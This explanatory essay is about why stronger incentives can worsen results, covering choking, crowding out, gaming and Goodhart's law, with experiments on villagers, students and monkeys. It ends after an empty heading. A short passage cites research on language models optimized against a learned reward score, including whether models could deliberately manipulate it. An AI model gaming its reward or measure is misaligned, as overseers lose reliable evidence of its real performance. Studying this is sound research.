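# Choking, Crowding Out and Gaming: Why Stronger Incentives Can Make Results Worse

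## Three links between an incentive and its purpose

An incentive is a reward or penalty that one party attaches to a result to get another party to produce more of it. Employers pay by the piece, governments offer bounties, and engineers train AI models by giving high scores to the outputs they prefer. A stronger incentive usually brings more of the rewarded result. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, a 2005 working paper by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, notes that productivity at one large company rose by 44 percent after it moved from hourly wages to pay per piece. But psychologists, economists and computer scientists have also collected cases in which a larger reward made results worse. Some blame nerves, some think that pay can spoil a task people would have gladly done for nothing, and others blame the number the reward was tied to.

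These explanations place the failure at different points between a reward and its purpose. Suppose a school district pays teachers a bonus for their pupils' test scores. The district's goal is for pupils to know more, but the rewarded measure is the test score, which it can count and pay for. The teacher's effort links the bonus to the score. Effort means the time, work and attention she puts in, not how well the teaching turns out. The strength of the incentive is how much the bonus changes when the score changes, so $100 a point is a stronger incentive than $10 a point, whatever the teacher's basic salary.

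For the bonus to work, a stronger incentive must raise effort, more effort must raise the scores, and higher scores must mean that the pupils know more. Ariely and colleagues state the first two conditions as the assumptions behind expecting people to do better for more money. They didn't need the third because their experiments used games, where the goal is a good score, but a school district needs it because its goal is for pupils to learn.

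Suppose each quantity depended only on the one before it: effort *e* on incentive strength *b*, the measure *m* on effort, and the goal *g* on the measure. The goal's response to the incentive would then be a product of three slopes,

dg/db = g′(m) · m′(e) · e′(b),

and the goal could decline only if at least one of the slopes were negative. Real incentives are messier than this. High stakes can spoil a performance directly, with effort unchanged, and a teacher can raise scores by methods that teach and by methods that don't, so the goal depends on how the score rose as well as on how far. Still, the formula suggests what to look for in a case where more reward brought worse results, namely the earliest quantity in the chain that turned down.

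### Which quantity turns down

Crowding out breaks the link between reward and effort. People do many things out of intrinsic motivation, without any outside reward, and a payment or a fine can weaken that motivation. If a payment is too small to make up for the loss, people try less than they would have without it, and both the measured result and progress toward the goal decline. Ariely and colleagues cite experiments by Gneezy and Rustichini in which small payments reduced effort in this way.

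Choking breaks the link between effort and performance. People who choke try at least as hard as before but do worse because the stakes are high. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms. A golfer who starts to think about her swing replaces practiced, automatic control with slower conscious control. Strong motivation narrows attention, which hurts performance on tasks that require making an unusual connection. Thoughts of a large prize can also distract people from the task. As early as 1908, Yerkes and Dodson reported that rodents learned fastest to tell a safe area from one that gave electric shocks when the shocks were of medium strength. Ariely and colleagues tested the link between effort and performance with very large payments, most famously in rural India.

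Gaming breaks the link between the measure and the goal, because people knowingly raise the rewarded measure in ways that do not serve the goal. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case from Hanoi. In 1902, French officials who feared bubonic plague paid rat catchers for each corpse. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead and opened the offer to the whole population at one cent a tail. Residents brought in thousands. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents had begun to farm rats. The program had increased both effort and the number of tails collected, but when officials ended it, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

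| Cause | Effort | Rewarded measure | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | falls | falls | falls |
| Choking | holds or rises | falls | falls |
| Gaming | rises, but less of it serves the goal | rises | stalls or falls |

The causes also tend to produce curves of different shapes. A response is non-monotone if it changes direction at least once as the incentive grows, and an inverted U is a non-monotone curve that rises and then falls. Choking should give an inverted U in the measure, since moderate stakes help and extreme ones hurt. Crowding out is more likely to give the reverse, a drop when a small payment is introduced and a recovery once the payment is large enough. Gaming can give an inverted U in the goal while the measure keeps rising. A plot of the measure alone will therefore miss gaming, and a plot of the goal alone may show the same downturn for causes that have little in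 common.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

What happened to the count of rat tails is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. In Marilyn Strathern's popular phrasing, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a tighter definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy (a measure that stands in for the goal) to collapse. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

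In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing the highest-scoring cases also means choosing cases that the measure overrates. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which produces a very tall team that includes some people who cannot play well.

In *extremal* Goodhart, pushing the measure to extreme values leads to conditions where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits, so its highest readings do not relate to wind damage the way its ordinary readings do.

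*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone pursuing a goal acts on the measure, or on something that connects it with the goal, and so breaks the relationship that made the measure informative. For example, a teacher who wants her students to learn might write higher marks on their papers, which raises the marks without improving their learning.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second party with its own purposes exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the cobra bounty, a perhaps legendary story from colonial India in which people bred snakes to kill them for the reward.

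If the teacher changed the marks to collect a bonus from the district, the case would be adversarial rather than causal, and it would be gaming. The other varieties can occur without anyone cheating or even noticing. That matters for AI models, because it is often unclear whether a model is capable of cheating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) optimized language models against a learned score and did not expect adversarial effects, because it considered the models too weak to manipulate the score on purpose.

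An imperfect measure does not by itself make the goal turn down. In the simplest regressional model the measure is the goal plus a random error, M = G + ε. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ²(G) and σ²(ε), then a case that scores *m* has an expected goal value of

m · σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(ε)).

With equal variances, a case that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, and a case that scores 20 is worth 10. Harder selection still improves the goal, but by less than the scores suggest, and the gap between score and worth grows without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize the distinction between a weak version of the law, under which further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, and a strong version, under which it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the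 tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. Finding out whether a measure will merely disappoint or do damage therefore requires examining its errors.

### Cab drivers who went home early

The response to an incentive can also fall for a reason other than crowding out, choking or gaming. The best-known possible example is New York taxi drivers. A driver who does not own his cab typically leases one for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, pays for fuel, keeps every fare and tip, and stops when he likes. His hourly earnings are the incentive, and the hours he chooses to work are his effort. Under standard economic theory, he should drive longer on good days and go home early on bad ones.

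Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found instead that hours fell significantly as hourly earnings rose in two of their three samples. Among inexperienced drivers, the elasticity (the percentage change in hours for each one percent change in hourly earnings) averaged about −1. On a day that paid 10 percent more per hour, an inexperienced driver worked roughly 10 percent less and took home about the same money. They suggested that drivers set a daily earnings target and have much less reason to keep working once they reach it.

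This does not resemble any of the three causes. A busy day does not spoil a love of driving, the drivers earned more per hour, and each fare stood for a passenger who got where he was going. Yet the drivers' effort fell, as it does in crowding out, so falling effort is not enough to identify crowding out. A further test is what people do when the pay is zero. Someone whose motivation a small payment has crowded out would have done more for nothing, whereas a cab driver with a target would not have worked at all.

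Later work has disputed the finding itself. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, the economist Henry Farber argued that a driver's decision to stop or carry on after each trip depends much more on hours already worked than on money already earned. Crawford and Meng extended his analysis on the same data and concluded that drivers had reference points for both income and hours. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) replaced the small collections of handwritten trip sheets with the records of every trip in every New York taxi from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when earnings rose, whether or not they could have foreseen the rise, and few had a clearly negative elasticity. New drivers who responded weakly were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to respond more strongly.

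Farber also modelled a driver with an earnings target, for whom a dollar earned below the target is worth 1 + α and a dollar above it 1 − α. Even this driver's hours rise with the hourly wage when it is low, fall over a middle band, and rise again above the band. Within the band he stops as soon as he reaches the target *T*, so his hours are *T* divided by the hourly wage. The band can be narrow. If α is 0.2 and the elasticity of hours with respect to the wage is 1 outside the band, its upper edge is only about 22 percent above its lower one.

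Farber's evidence on the New York drivers is much stronger because his data covered all of them, but it does not rule out earnings targets elsewhere. He calls the evidence from other trades mixed, and mentions bicycle messengers who worked more in months with high piece rates but fewer hours per day. An earnings target is at least a coherent reason for effort to fall, so anyone who explains a decline in another setting differently has to rule it out.

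### One law for every decline?

Some writers hold that these distinctions obscure a single phenomenon. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), starts from overfitting. A model in training at first improves on both its training examples and new ones, but later its results on new examples get worse while it keeps improving on the training examples. He proposes a strong version of Goodhart's law, that effective optimization of a measure will make the thing it is meant to measure worse. He sees this at work in schools, science, politics and addiction, though he allows that his examples are "possibly facile". His own illustration shows that greater capacity to optimize can also improve results. When both are fitted to the same ten data points, a model with ten parameters swings wildly between them, while one with 10,000 parameters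 passes through them smoothly.

John and colleagues state the idea more carefully and call it *proxy failure*. A measure comes under pressure to diverge from its goal, even if no one intends it, when rewards or selection depend on the measure and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the measure without advancing the goal. John and colleagues apply this to peacocks' tails and to addictive drugs, which act directly on the brain's dopamine signal, a stand-in for value. Other forces may hold the pressure in check. An interview published by the University of Bonn (2023) gives the example of market competition, where a firm whose internal indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive.

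The law explains both the Hanoi bounty and why such stories turn up in otherwise unrelated fields. It is much less useful for explaining choking. When high stakes spoil a teacher's lessons, her pupils learn less and their scores drop, so the scores are still a good guide to what they know and there is no gap for the law to explain.

Goodhart's law can be read broadly enough to cover choking and crowding out, but it then fits any curve that bends downward, including a cab driver's hours, and no longer implies anything about which quantity will turn first. On this reading, an employer who raises the stakes is using motivation as a proxy for performance, and choking is extremal Goodhart because the old relationship between the two fails past some point. Pay might likewise count as a proxy for willingness, which would make crowding out a causal Goodhart effect. The remedy depends on which quantity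 turns first, since a player who chokes needs lower stakes and the officials in Hanoi needed to count something else.

So the narrower claim is the one worth testing, for both bank employees and language models. The test is whether the rewarded measure kept rising while performance on the goal fell, as Goodhart's law in its ordinary sense requires, or whether both fell. If both fell, it also matters whether people were still trying.

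## Games for a month's spending money in rural India

A test for choking needs stakes high enough to unsettle people and a way to tell whether they are still trying. Ariely and colleagues met the first requirement by running their main experiment in rural India, where a few dollars were worth weeks of ordinary spending. In late 2002, research assistants from a college in Madurai, who did not know what the researchers expected to find, ran six games with 87 residents of a rural town, one person at a time. The players averaged 5.6 years of schooling, and about a quarter had none. About half owned a television, and none owned a car.

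The experimenters randomly assigned each player to a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Monthly spending in rural India averaged 495 rupees per person, so the largest prize for a single game equaled about 25 days' spending. Someone who won the 400-rupee prize in all six games would have earned 2,400 rupees. In *Incentives*, a set of course notes on business decisions, Collins equates the maximum totals for the three groups to about a day's, two weeks' and five months' pay.

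A player earned the full prize for a game by reaching a level the experimenters called "very good", half the prize for reaching "good", and nothing for anything less. The games required different abilities. Packing Quarters was a puzzle in which eight metal quarter circles fit easily into a frame, but a ninth fits only if the player arranges them all in a particular way. Simon and a digit-recall game required concentration. Labyrinth (steering a steel ball past holes), Dart Ball and Roll-Up (moving two rods apart and together to drop a ball into the farthest hole) required a steady hand.

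| Game | "Good" (half prize) | "Very good" (full prize) | Share of possible earnings won at 4 rupees | At 40 | At 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | done in 240 seconds | done in 120 seconds | 26.8% | 38.3% | 5.2% |
| Simon | repeats 6 lights | repeats 8 lights | 48.2% | 46.7% | 24.2% |
| Digit recall | 4 of 14 tries right | 6 of 14 | 53.6% | 55.0% | 39.7% |
| Labyrinth | past the 7th hole | past the 9th hole | 42.9% | 26.7% | 15.6% |
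| Dart Ball | 5 of 20 on target | 8 of 20 | 17.9% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| Roll-Up | 4 of 20 in the farthest hole | 6 of 20 | 23.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% |
| All six | | | 35.4% | 36.7% | 19.5% |

### Flat, then down

Raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees had almost no effect on performance, but raising it to 400 cut the share of possible earnings that players won nearly in half. "Very good" results fell from 25.6 percent of games at the lowest prize (43 of 168) and 22.2 percent at the middle one to 6.3 percent at the highest (11 of 174). None of the 29 people playing Packing Quarters for 400 rupees finished within two minutes, although 17 of the 58 playing for less did. Players in the highest group still earned about 470 rupees each on average, compared with 8 or 9 in the lowest group, so the experimenters paid over 50 times as much for worse play.

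The averages do not rise before they fall, although the pattern is often described as an inverted U and Ariely and colleagues compare some of their games to the Yerkes-Dodson curve. Results in Packing Quarters and Dart Ball improved between 4 and 40 rupees, but the groups had only 28 to 30 people each and neither improvement was distinguishable from chance. In Labyrinth, results fell with each increase in the reward. Ariely and colleagues suggest that 4 rupees was already enough to bring out people's best. That may be right, but there was no unpaid group, so the experiment cannot show that any reward improved on no reward.

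The pay thresholds also make the decline in performance look steeper than it was. In Simon, the average score fell by a fifth between the lowest and highest stakes, from 6.5 lights to 5.2, while the share of possible earnings fell by half. In digit recall, correct answers fell only from 4.9 to 4.6 out of 14, but earnings fell by a quarter. A player who narrowly misses a threshold loses the whole step in pay, which matters to anyone who pays bonuses in steps.

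The experimenters wanted good scores, paid for them and got worse ones. This is not a Goodhart effect, because the measure and the goal fell together. Smaller prizes would have helped the players in rural Madurai, but a better measure would not have, because the measure was already accurate.

### Effort that nobody measured

Choking also requires that people were still trying, but the experimenters did not measure effort in the Indian games. In Packing Quarters, the high-stakes group averaged 236 of the 240 seconds allowed, because 26 of the 29 players failed to finish. A player who gave up after a minute would have had the same score as one who kept trying until time ran out.

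Effort might have fallen for at least two reasons. The more plausible is discouragement. People may take a huge prize as a sign that the task is close to impossible, and stop trying. Players might also have had an earnings target, like the one proposed for New York cab drivers, so that someone who won 400 rupees in an early game tried less hard in the rest. That seems unlikely, since another 400 rupees was still worth more than three weeks' spending and the puzzle lasted four minutes at most.

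A second experiment, with 24 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), bears on both possibilities. Ariely and colleagues ran it near the end of a semester, when students tend to be short of money, and gave everyone two four-minute tasks. In the adding task, students searched grids of 12 numbers for the two that added up to 10. In the key-pressing task, they alternated between the "v" and "n" keys as fast as they could. After an unpaid practice round, each student did both tasks once for low stakes and once for high stakes, and half of the students started with the high stakes. At low stakes, students earned $15 for solving 10 grids and $1.50 for each further grid, up to $30. They also earned $15 for 600 key alternations and 10 cents for each further one, up to about $30. At high stakes, every payment was ten times larger.

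The larger payments improved key-pressing and hurt adding, which is the best evidence in the paper that high stakes did not simply make people give up. The same students in the same session pressed keys faster for $300 than for $30, so they wanted the money and worked for it. The order of the two stakes made no significant difference, which the authors take as a sign that students were not guessing at a task's difficulty from the size of the reward. It is difficult to see why students would try harder at the keys and less hard at the sums, though that remains possible.

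The analysis of this experiment appears to treat the four results from each student as if they came from four different people. Ariely and colleagues report 91 error degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information an analysis has for estimating chance variation. Each of the 24 students had a result for two tasks at two levels of pay, which makes 96 results. Subtracting the five quantities that a simple version of the analysis estimates leaves 91. With 24 students in two order groups, the usual repeated-measures analysis would leave 22.

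The slip, if it was one, probably didn't create the result. Recomputing the test for adding with 22 degrees of freedom, and changing nothing else, raises the probability of so large a drop in earnings by chance from 0.014 to about 0.02. A proper paired test may well have been more sensitive than the one used, because each student served as his or her own comparison, and someone who adds quickly for $30 probably also adds quickly for $300. The result for adding is fragile because the drop narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (0.056 against 0.05) when measured by how many students reached the threshold for any payment instead of by how much they earned. The gain in key-pressing was clear on both measures.

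In a third experiment, 39 students at the University of Chicago solved anagrams in groups of seven or eight. Each one-minute trial contained three anagrams, and every correct answer paid 33 cents. In ten trials, everyone worked in private. In 16 others, one student at a time stood beside the experimenter and worked from an enlarged page while the group watched. Students solved an average of 1.16 anagrams per trial in private and 0.67 in front of the group. Men and women did almost equally badly with an audience.

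The payment per anagram was the same in both settings, so this experiment did not test the effect of stronger financial incentives. Students did worse on the anagrams in public, but the design does not separate the effect of being watched from that of standing at the front of a room and reading from a big sheet of paper. Each student also had only about two turns in public.

### Why trying harder might hurt

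Ariely and colleagues drew on psychological research that gives more than one reason why a motivated person might do worse. Roy Baumeister, the psychologist whose 1984 work supplied the Roll-Up game, stressed self-monitoring, as when a golfer plays worse because she starts to think about her swing. Similarly, concentrating on not spilling a very full mug of coffee can make a spill more likely. A study of elite Australian basketball players found that they made a smaller share of their free throws in games than in training. Pressure may explain the difference, but players in a game are also tired.

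The other main account, that strong motivation narrows attention, has some experimental support. In an experiment published in 1979, McGraw and McCullers found that paying people made them worse at a problem that required them to drop a habitual way of solving it. Packing Quarters is a problem of this kind, because the arrangement that makes the first eight pieces easy to place leaves no room for the ninth. Of the six games, it was the one where performance fell most sharply.

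The researchers predicted from these accounts that high stakes would hurt performance on the puzzle and the games of skill more than on Simon and digit recall, where narrow, persistent concentration should help. But Simon showed one of the clearest declines, and recall also fell, though not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that each task may have its own best level of arousal, and that 400 rupees may have pushed people past it even on tasks that need concentration. This could be true, but it is hard to test with three prize levels, because a decline in any task could be explained by saying the stakes had pushed people past that task's unknown best level.

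Distraction is a simpler explanation and fits more of the results. Thinking about a month's spending money takes up some of the attention a person needs to remember lights and digits or to search a grid for two numbers. Pressing keys takes almost no thought, so extra motivation could improve performance there without distraction interfering. Students alternated between two keys better when more money was at stake, which self-monitoring has trouble explaining because that is about as automatic as a task can be. However, none of the three experiments measured what people were paying attention to, so distraction is inferred from which tasks people did worse on.

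### How far the evidence reaches

The Indian result is strong when all six games are combined. If the stakes had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the high-stakes group and either of the others would have appeared in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The analysis also has the degrees of freedom expected for 87 people, unlike that of the MIT experiment.

The evidence is weaker for individual games. The high-stakes group did significantly worse than the other two combined in only three games on earnings (Packing Quarters, Simon and Labyrinth) and only three on "very good" results (Packing Quarters, Simon and Roll-Up). The groups were so small that a real decline in the other games could easily have gone undetected, so the lack of a significant difference there does not show that large prizes did no harm. But it does count against the paper's summary that higher incentives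 led to worse performance in eight of the nine tasks across the three experiments. Only five of those tasks showed a significant decline on earnings or the equivalent measure, and Dart Ball players won a slightly larger share of the money at 400 rupees than at 4.

All these figures come from the 2005 working paper. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the article in 2009 with the same main conclusion, worded more firmly. Ariely and colleagues wrote in the 2005 abstract that high rewards "can have" detrimental effects, and in the 2009 abstract that very high rewards "had a detrimental effect", still "with some important exceptions". There seems to be no published replication of the Indian games with the same stakes, so the case for choking under very large payments still depends heavily on 29 people in one town.

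### A hundredfold bonus in Nairobi

The most informative later test was much larger. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi questions that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two of a different type for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, paid if a randomly chosen one of the two answers was correct. The larger bonus was about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. The laboratory has a policy of never deceiving participants, and about two thirds of the students later remembered the amounts exactly, so most probably believed the offer.

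Some questions tested whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Others tested whether people take account of how rare something is. Suppose that 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer, that the test detects 80 percent of those cases, and that it also gives a positive result for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive then has a probability of cancer of

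(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8 percent,

and most people guess far too high. A third type asked which of four cards one must turn over to check a rule. The researchers wrote the cancer and card questions in both an abstract version and a more familiar one, such as checking for underage drinkers in a bar.

| Question type | Extra time taken at high stakes | Correct at 130 shillings | Correct at 13,000 shillings |
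|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive trap (bat and ball) | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Rare conditions, abstract | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Rare conditions, familiar | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, familiar | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Students offered the larger bonus spent 39 percent longer on each question on average, but the only statistically significant change in their accuracy was a gain on the intuitive traps. A sixth task measured anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. Students took 24 percent longer on this task with the larger bonus, but the number pulled their estimates as strongly as it did with the small one. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and graduate-level students to forecast the results, and these forecasters expected accuracy to improve by about a quarter between the small bonus and the large one.

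Higher stakes therefore increased effort, if time is a fair measure of it, but the extra effort barely improved results. Within each payment level, an additional minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that people got these questions wrong mostly because they lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which more time does not provide.

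Here extra effort failed to help, whereas in choking performance gets worse even as people try hard. *Performance under pressure and its impact on compensation* (2025), a study of professional basketball, defines choking as performance that deteriorates under stress although the person has the necessary skills. Someone who cannot do the cancer calculation for any bonus therefore cannot choke on it, and accuracy on the abstract questions had little room to fall, since only 11 to 19 percent of answers were right at the small bonus. But students did have the skills for many of the bat-and-ball and bar questions, and on those their accuracy held or improved. Pooled over the five types in the table, the high-stakes students were 3.7 percentage points more accurate, a gain that could be chance, but the results rule out a drop anywhere near the 16 points that the Indian players lost in earnings.

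The Nairobi students were also no less confident in their answers when the bonus was large, which is some evidence against the idea that a big prize discourages people by making a task look hard.

Differences in design might explain why the experiments' results conflict. The students in Nairobi had up to 100 minutes and none used them all, so a student distracted by the money could take an extra minute to recover. The Indian players had either a fixed number of tries or four minutes, the MIT students had four minutes, and the Chicago students had one. Players with only a few minutes could not make up the time they lost thinking about the prize.

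The stakes also differed. Students in Nairobi could win at most about 1.3 months of typical spending. The Indian players with the middle prize could win about half a month's spending in total, and they did as well as those playing for almost nothing. The players who did badly could win nearly five months' spending. The Nairobi bonus falls between these two amounts, so both results could be right if choking starts somewhere above a month's spending. Nobody has tested the same games at the amounts in between.

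## Monkeys reaching for a rare jackpot

Each villager in the Indian experiment played for one size of prize, so the results compare different people at different stakes. Researchers need many trials at every stake to see the same performer improve and then get worse as the stakes rise, but few can afford hundreds of prizes worth months of pay. The sums laboratories offer rarely excite people as much as a piano competition in front of judges, according to *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline*.

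Large rewards cost less to offer monkeys than people, because a monkey's jackpot is only a larger drink. In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues (2021) trained three rhesus monkeys to move a cursor on a screen with their hands. The monkey held the cursor on a starting spot while a target appeared, and a shape or color inside the target showed how much liquid the monkey could win. After a short delay the starting spot vanished, signaling the monkey to move the cursor to the target within a time limit and hold it there for 400 milliseconds. The researchers adjusted the target's size and the time limit for each animal to keep the task hard.

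Rewards came in four sizes: small, medium, large and jackpot. The jackpot was ten times the medium reward and appeared at random on 5 percent of trials. The monkeys understood the symbols. When two targets offered different rewards, they chose the larger reward over 95 percent of the time, and they chose the jackpot every time it was offered.

All three monkeys succeeded more often as the reward grew from small to large, but less often at the jackpot than at the large reward. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

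| Monkey | Small to large | Large to jackpot | Jackpot compared with small | Sessions with choking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | +8.0 | −25.2 | −17.2 | 6 of 6 |
| F | +8.1 | −9.6 | −1.5 | 7 of 8 |
| E | +24.5 | −17.2 | +7.3 | 11 of 11 |

Each animal's performance followed an inverted U, which the Indian averages did not show. Monkey E's small reward was no liquid at all, so its results include the no-reward condition that was missing in India. The monkey did better for a jackpot than for nothing, but worse than for an ordinary large reward.

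Monkey F still choked after nearly a month of jackpots, and the drop in performance appeared in both halves of the day's work. This counts against the idea that a monkey stops caring once it has drunk enough, like a person who has reached an earnings target.

### Big and rare

The researchers next tested whether the jackpot did harm because it was big or because it was rare. They ran extra sessions with Monkey E, adding a fifth symbol. In some sessions, the new symbol signaled a large reward but appeared as rarely as the jackpot. Success on those trials was 4.1 points lower than for the ordinary large reward, which could be chance, while success for the real jackpot was 14.3 points lower. In other sessions, the new symbol signaled a full jackpot but appeared as often as the ordinary rewards. Success then fell by 4.5 points, which could also be chance, compared with 14.8 points for the rare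 jackpot.

A successful reach earned the same amount of liquid whether the jackpot was common or rare, yet the monkey's success rate was about 10 percentage points lower for the rare one. A curve that plots performance against reward size would miss this difference. The monkey may have valued the rare jackpot more, since it chose that symbol over the common one in four of five trials. Or it may have learned a bad habit in response to the older symbol. Five trials are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the comparison rests on one animal.

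### Too much care

With small rewards, the monkeys more often overshot, passing through the target without stopping. With the jackpot at stake, all three more often undershot, so the hand landed short or was still moving when time ran out.

Smoulder and colleagues found the reason in how the monkeys moved. A reach begins with a fast push, probably not guided by vision, and ends with a slower approach that the monkey can correct by sight. As the reward grew, the push covered less of the distance and the monkeys spent longer on the last third of it. They became steadily more cautious, and this trend never reversed.

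A steady change like this is enough to produce an inverted U. Suppose that reaches land at normally distributed points along the line to the target, with standard deviation σ, and that on average they land a distance μ beyond its center. If the target extends a distance *w* on either side of the center, the success rate is

Φ((w − μ)/σ) − Φ((−w − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The rate is highest when μ is zero. If *w* equals σ, it is 68 percent at that point and 48 percent when the average reach is one standard deviation too long or too short. A monkey whose reaches get steadily shorter, from slightly too long to clearly too short, will therefore hit the target more often at first and then less often.

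Smoulder and colleagues interpreted the extra caution as a sign of self-monitoring. At the jackpot, the monkeys also started before the signal more often, which looks more like impatience, and Monkey N drifted out of the target more often after reaching it. The time limit was not the whole cause either, because Monkey F also choked on a second task in which it had two seconds to steer the cursor along a set path.

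### What happened in the motor cortex

The Indian experiment did not show whether the players had stopped trying, but recordings from monkeys' brains bear on that question. In *A neural basis of choking under pressure* (*Neuron*, September 2024), Smoulder, Marino and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons in three monkeys doing the same kind of task. The neurons were in the motor and premotor cortex, which prepare and start movements.

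The team considered three ways a jackpot might disrupt how a monkey prepares to reach. The motor cortex might receive a weaker reward signal at the jackpot, as if the animal had lost interest. The reward might push the average state of the neurons toward the best one for the coming movement and then past it. Or the jackpot might make preparation vary more from trial to trial. The team focused its analysis on a fifth of a second around the go signal, when the monkey already knew both the target and the reward.

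Of 459 neurons, 300 changed their firing rate with the size of the reward. The rate rose or fell steadily up to the jackpot in 274 of those, and followed an inverted U in only 18. The monkeys' brains therefore registered the jackpot as bigger than a large reward, which is good evidence that the animals had not given up.

The problem appeared in how the neurons represented the target. The researchers treated each neuron's firing rate as one coordinate, so the activity of the whole group at a given moment was a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. One direction in that space captured most of the variation due to reward, and a plane almost perpendicular to it captured most of the variation due to the target's position.

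As the reward rose from small to large, the points for different targets moved apart, making the planned reaches easier to tell apart from the activity. At the jackpot, the points moved closer together again. Smoulder and colleagues compare the shape to a rugby ball, with reward running along its length and the targets arranged around its circumference, which is widest near the middle.

They then measured how far the activity in each trial had moved from the center toward the point for that trial's target. On average, the distance was shorter before failed reaches than before successful ones, and shorter still before undershoots, while overshoots hardly differed from successes. Reactions were also slower when the distance was shorter. They propose that a very large reward pushes the neurons past their best state, which makes the planned reach less distinct, so the hand starts late or weakly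 and does not arrive in time.

The recordings link the failures to preparation, before the hand moves, whereas the earlier explanation was too much correction during the reach. Both could be true if a poorly prepared reach needs more correction. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change the brain activity to see whether performance changed. Bita Moghaddam, a neuroscientist who commented on the work for Scientific American's *The Brain Really Does Choke Under Pressure*, suggested looking at other brain regions, since several could be involved.

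### Forty mice and a law

Smoulder and colleagues describe the monkeys' success rates as a classic inverted U, and one of the two sources they cite for that shape is an experiment on mice. Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained 40 "dancing" mice to enter a white box instead of a black one by giving them an electric shock when they started into the black box. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it had chosen correctly on three days in a row, and they counted the tests it needed before its errors stopped. They made the choice easier or harder by changing how much the boxes differed in brightness.

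The table gives the average number of tests for each shock strength, in Yerkes and Dodson's units. A lower number means faster learning.

| Choice | 125–135 | 195 | 255 | 300 | 375 | 420 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 mice per shock) | 82.5 | 65 | 50 | | 55 | 42.5 | |
| Medium (4 mice per shock) | over 187 | | | 80 | | | 155 |
| Hard (2 mice per shock) | 255 | 120 | 155 | | 195 | | |

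Yerkes and Dodson had expected learning to speed up as the shock grew stronger, until the shock became injurious. That more or less happened on the easy choice, but on the other two the strongest shock slowed learning. They concluded that the harder the task, the weaker the shock that works best.

That conclusion depends heavily on the hard choice. The only shock that hurt learning on the medium choice was stronger than any used on the easy one, so those two curves might have had the same shape over the same range. The shocks used on the hard and easy choices do overlap. Raising the shock from 195 to 375 units cut the average on the easy choice from 65 tests to 55 and raised it on the hard choice from 120 to 195, but each of the hard averages comes from two mice.

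The experiment also differed greatly from choking. The shock punished errors instead of rewarding success, and the mice were learning a rule, whereas a person who chokes already has the skill. Mice under strong shocks chose less carefully, while monkeys facing a jackpot were too careful.

Psychologists nevertheless turned the result into the Yerkes-Dodson law, which textbooks use to explain how stress affects human performance. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, call the original paper "more cited than read" and only tangentially related to people working under stress. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen's 1994 critique of the law was also often miscited. Teigen (2017), in *En artikkel for alle årstider*, complains that the more often others cited it, the smaller the share who cited it correctly.

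The data still have some value. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* notes that the 1908 paper had tiny groups and no statistical analysis, but lists later replications in cats, rats and people. Research on monkeys also gives some support for the role of difficulty. Di Bello and colleagues (2025) recorded from the premotor cortex of two monkeys and found that rewards influenced neural activity and movement preparation more when the task was harder. The fair reading is that strong incentives can hurt performance on hard tasks, but the mouse data don't show how strong the incentives must be or which tasks are affected.

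### A hundred dollars to lose

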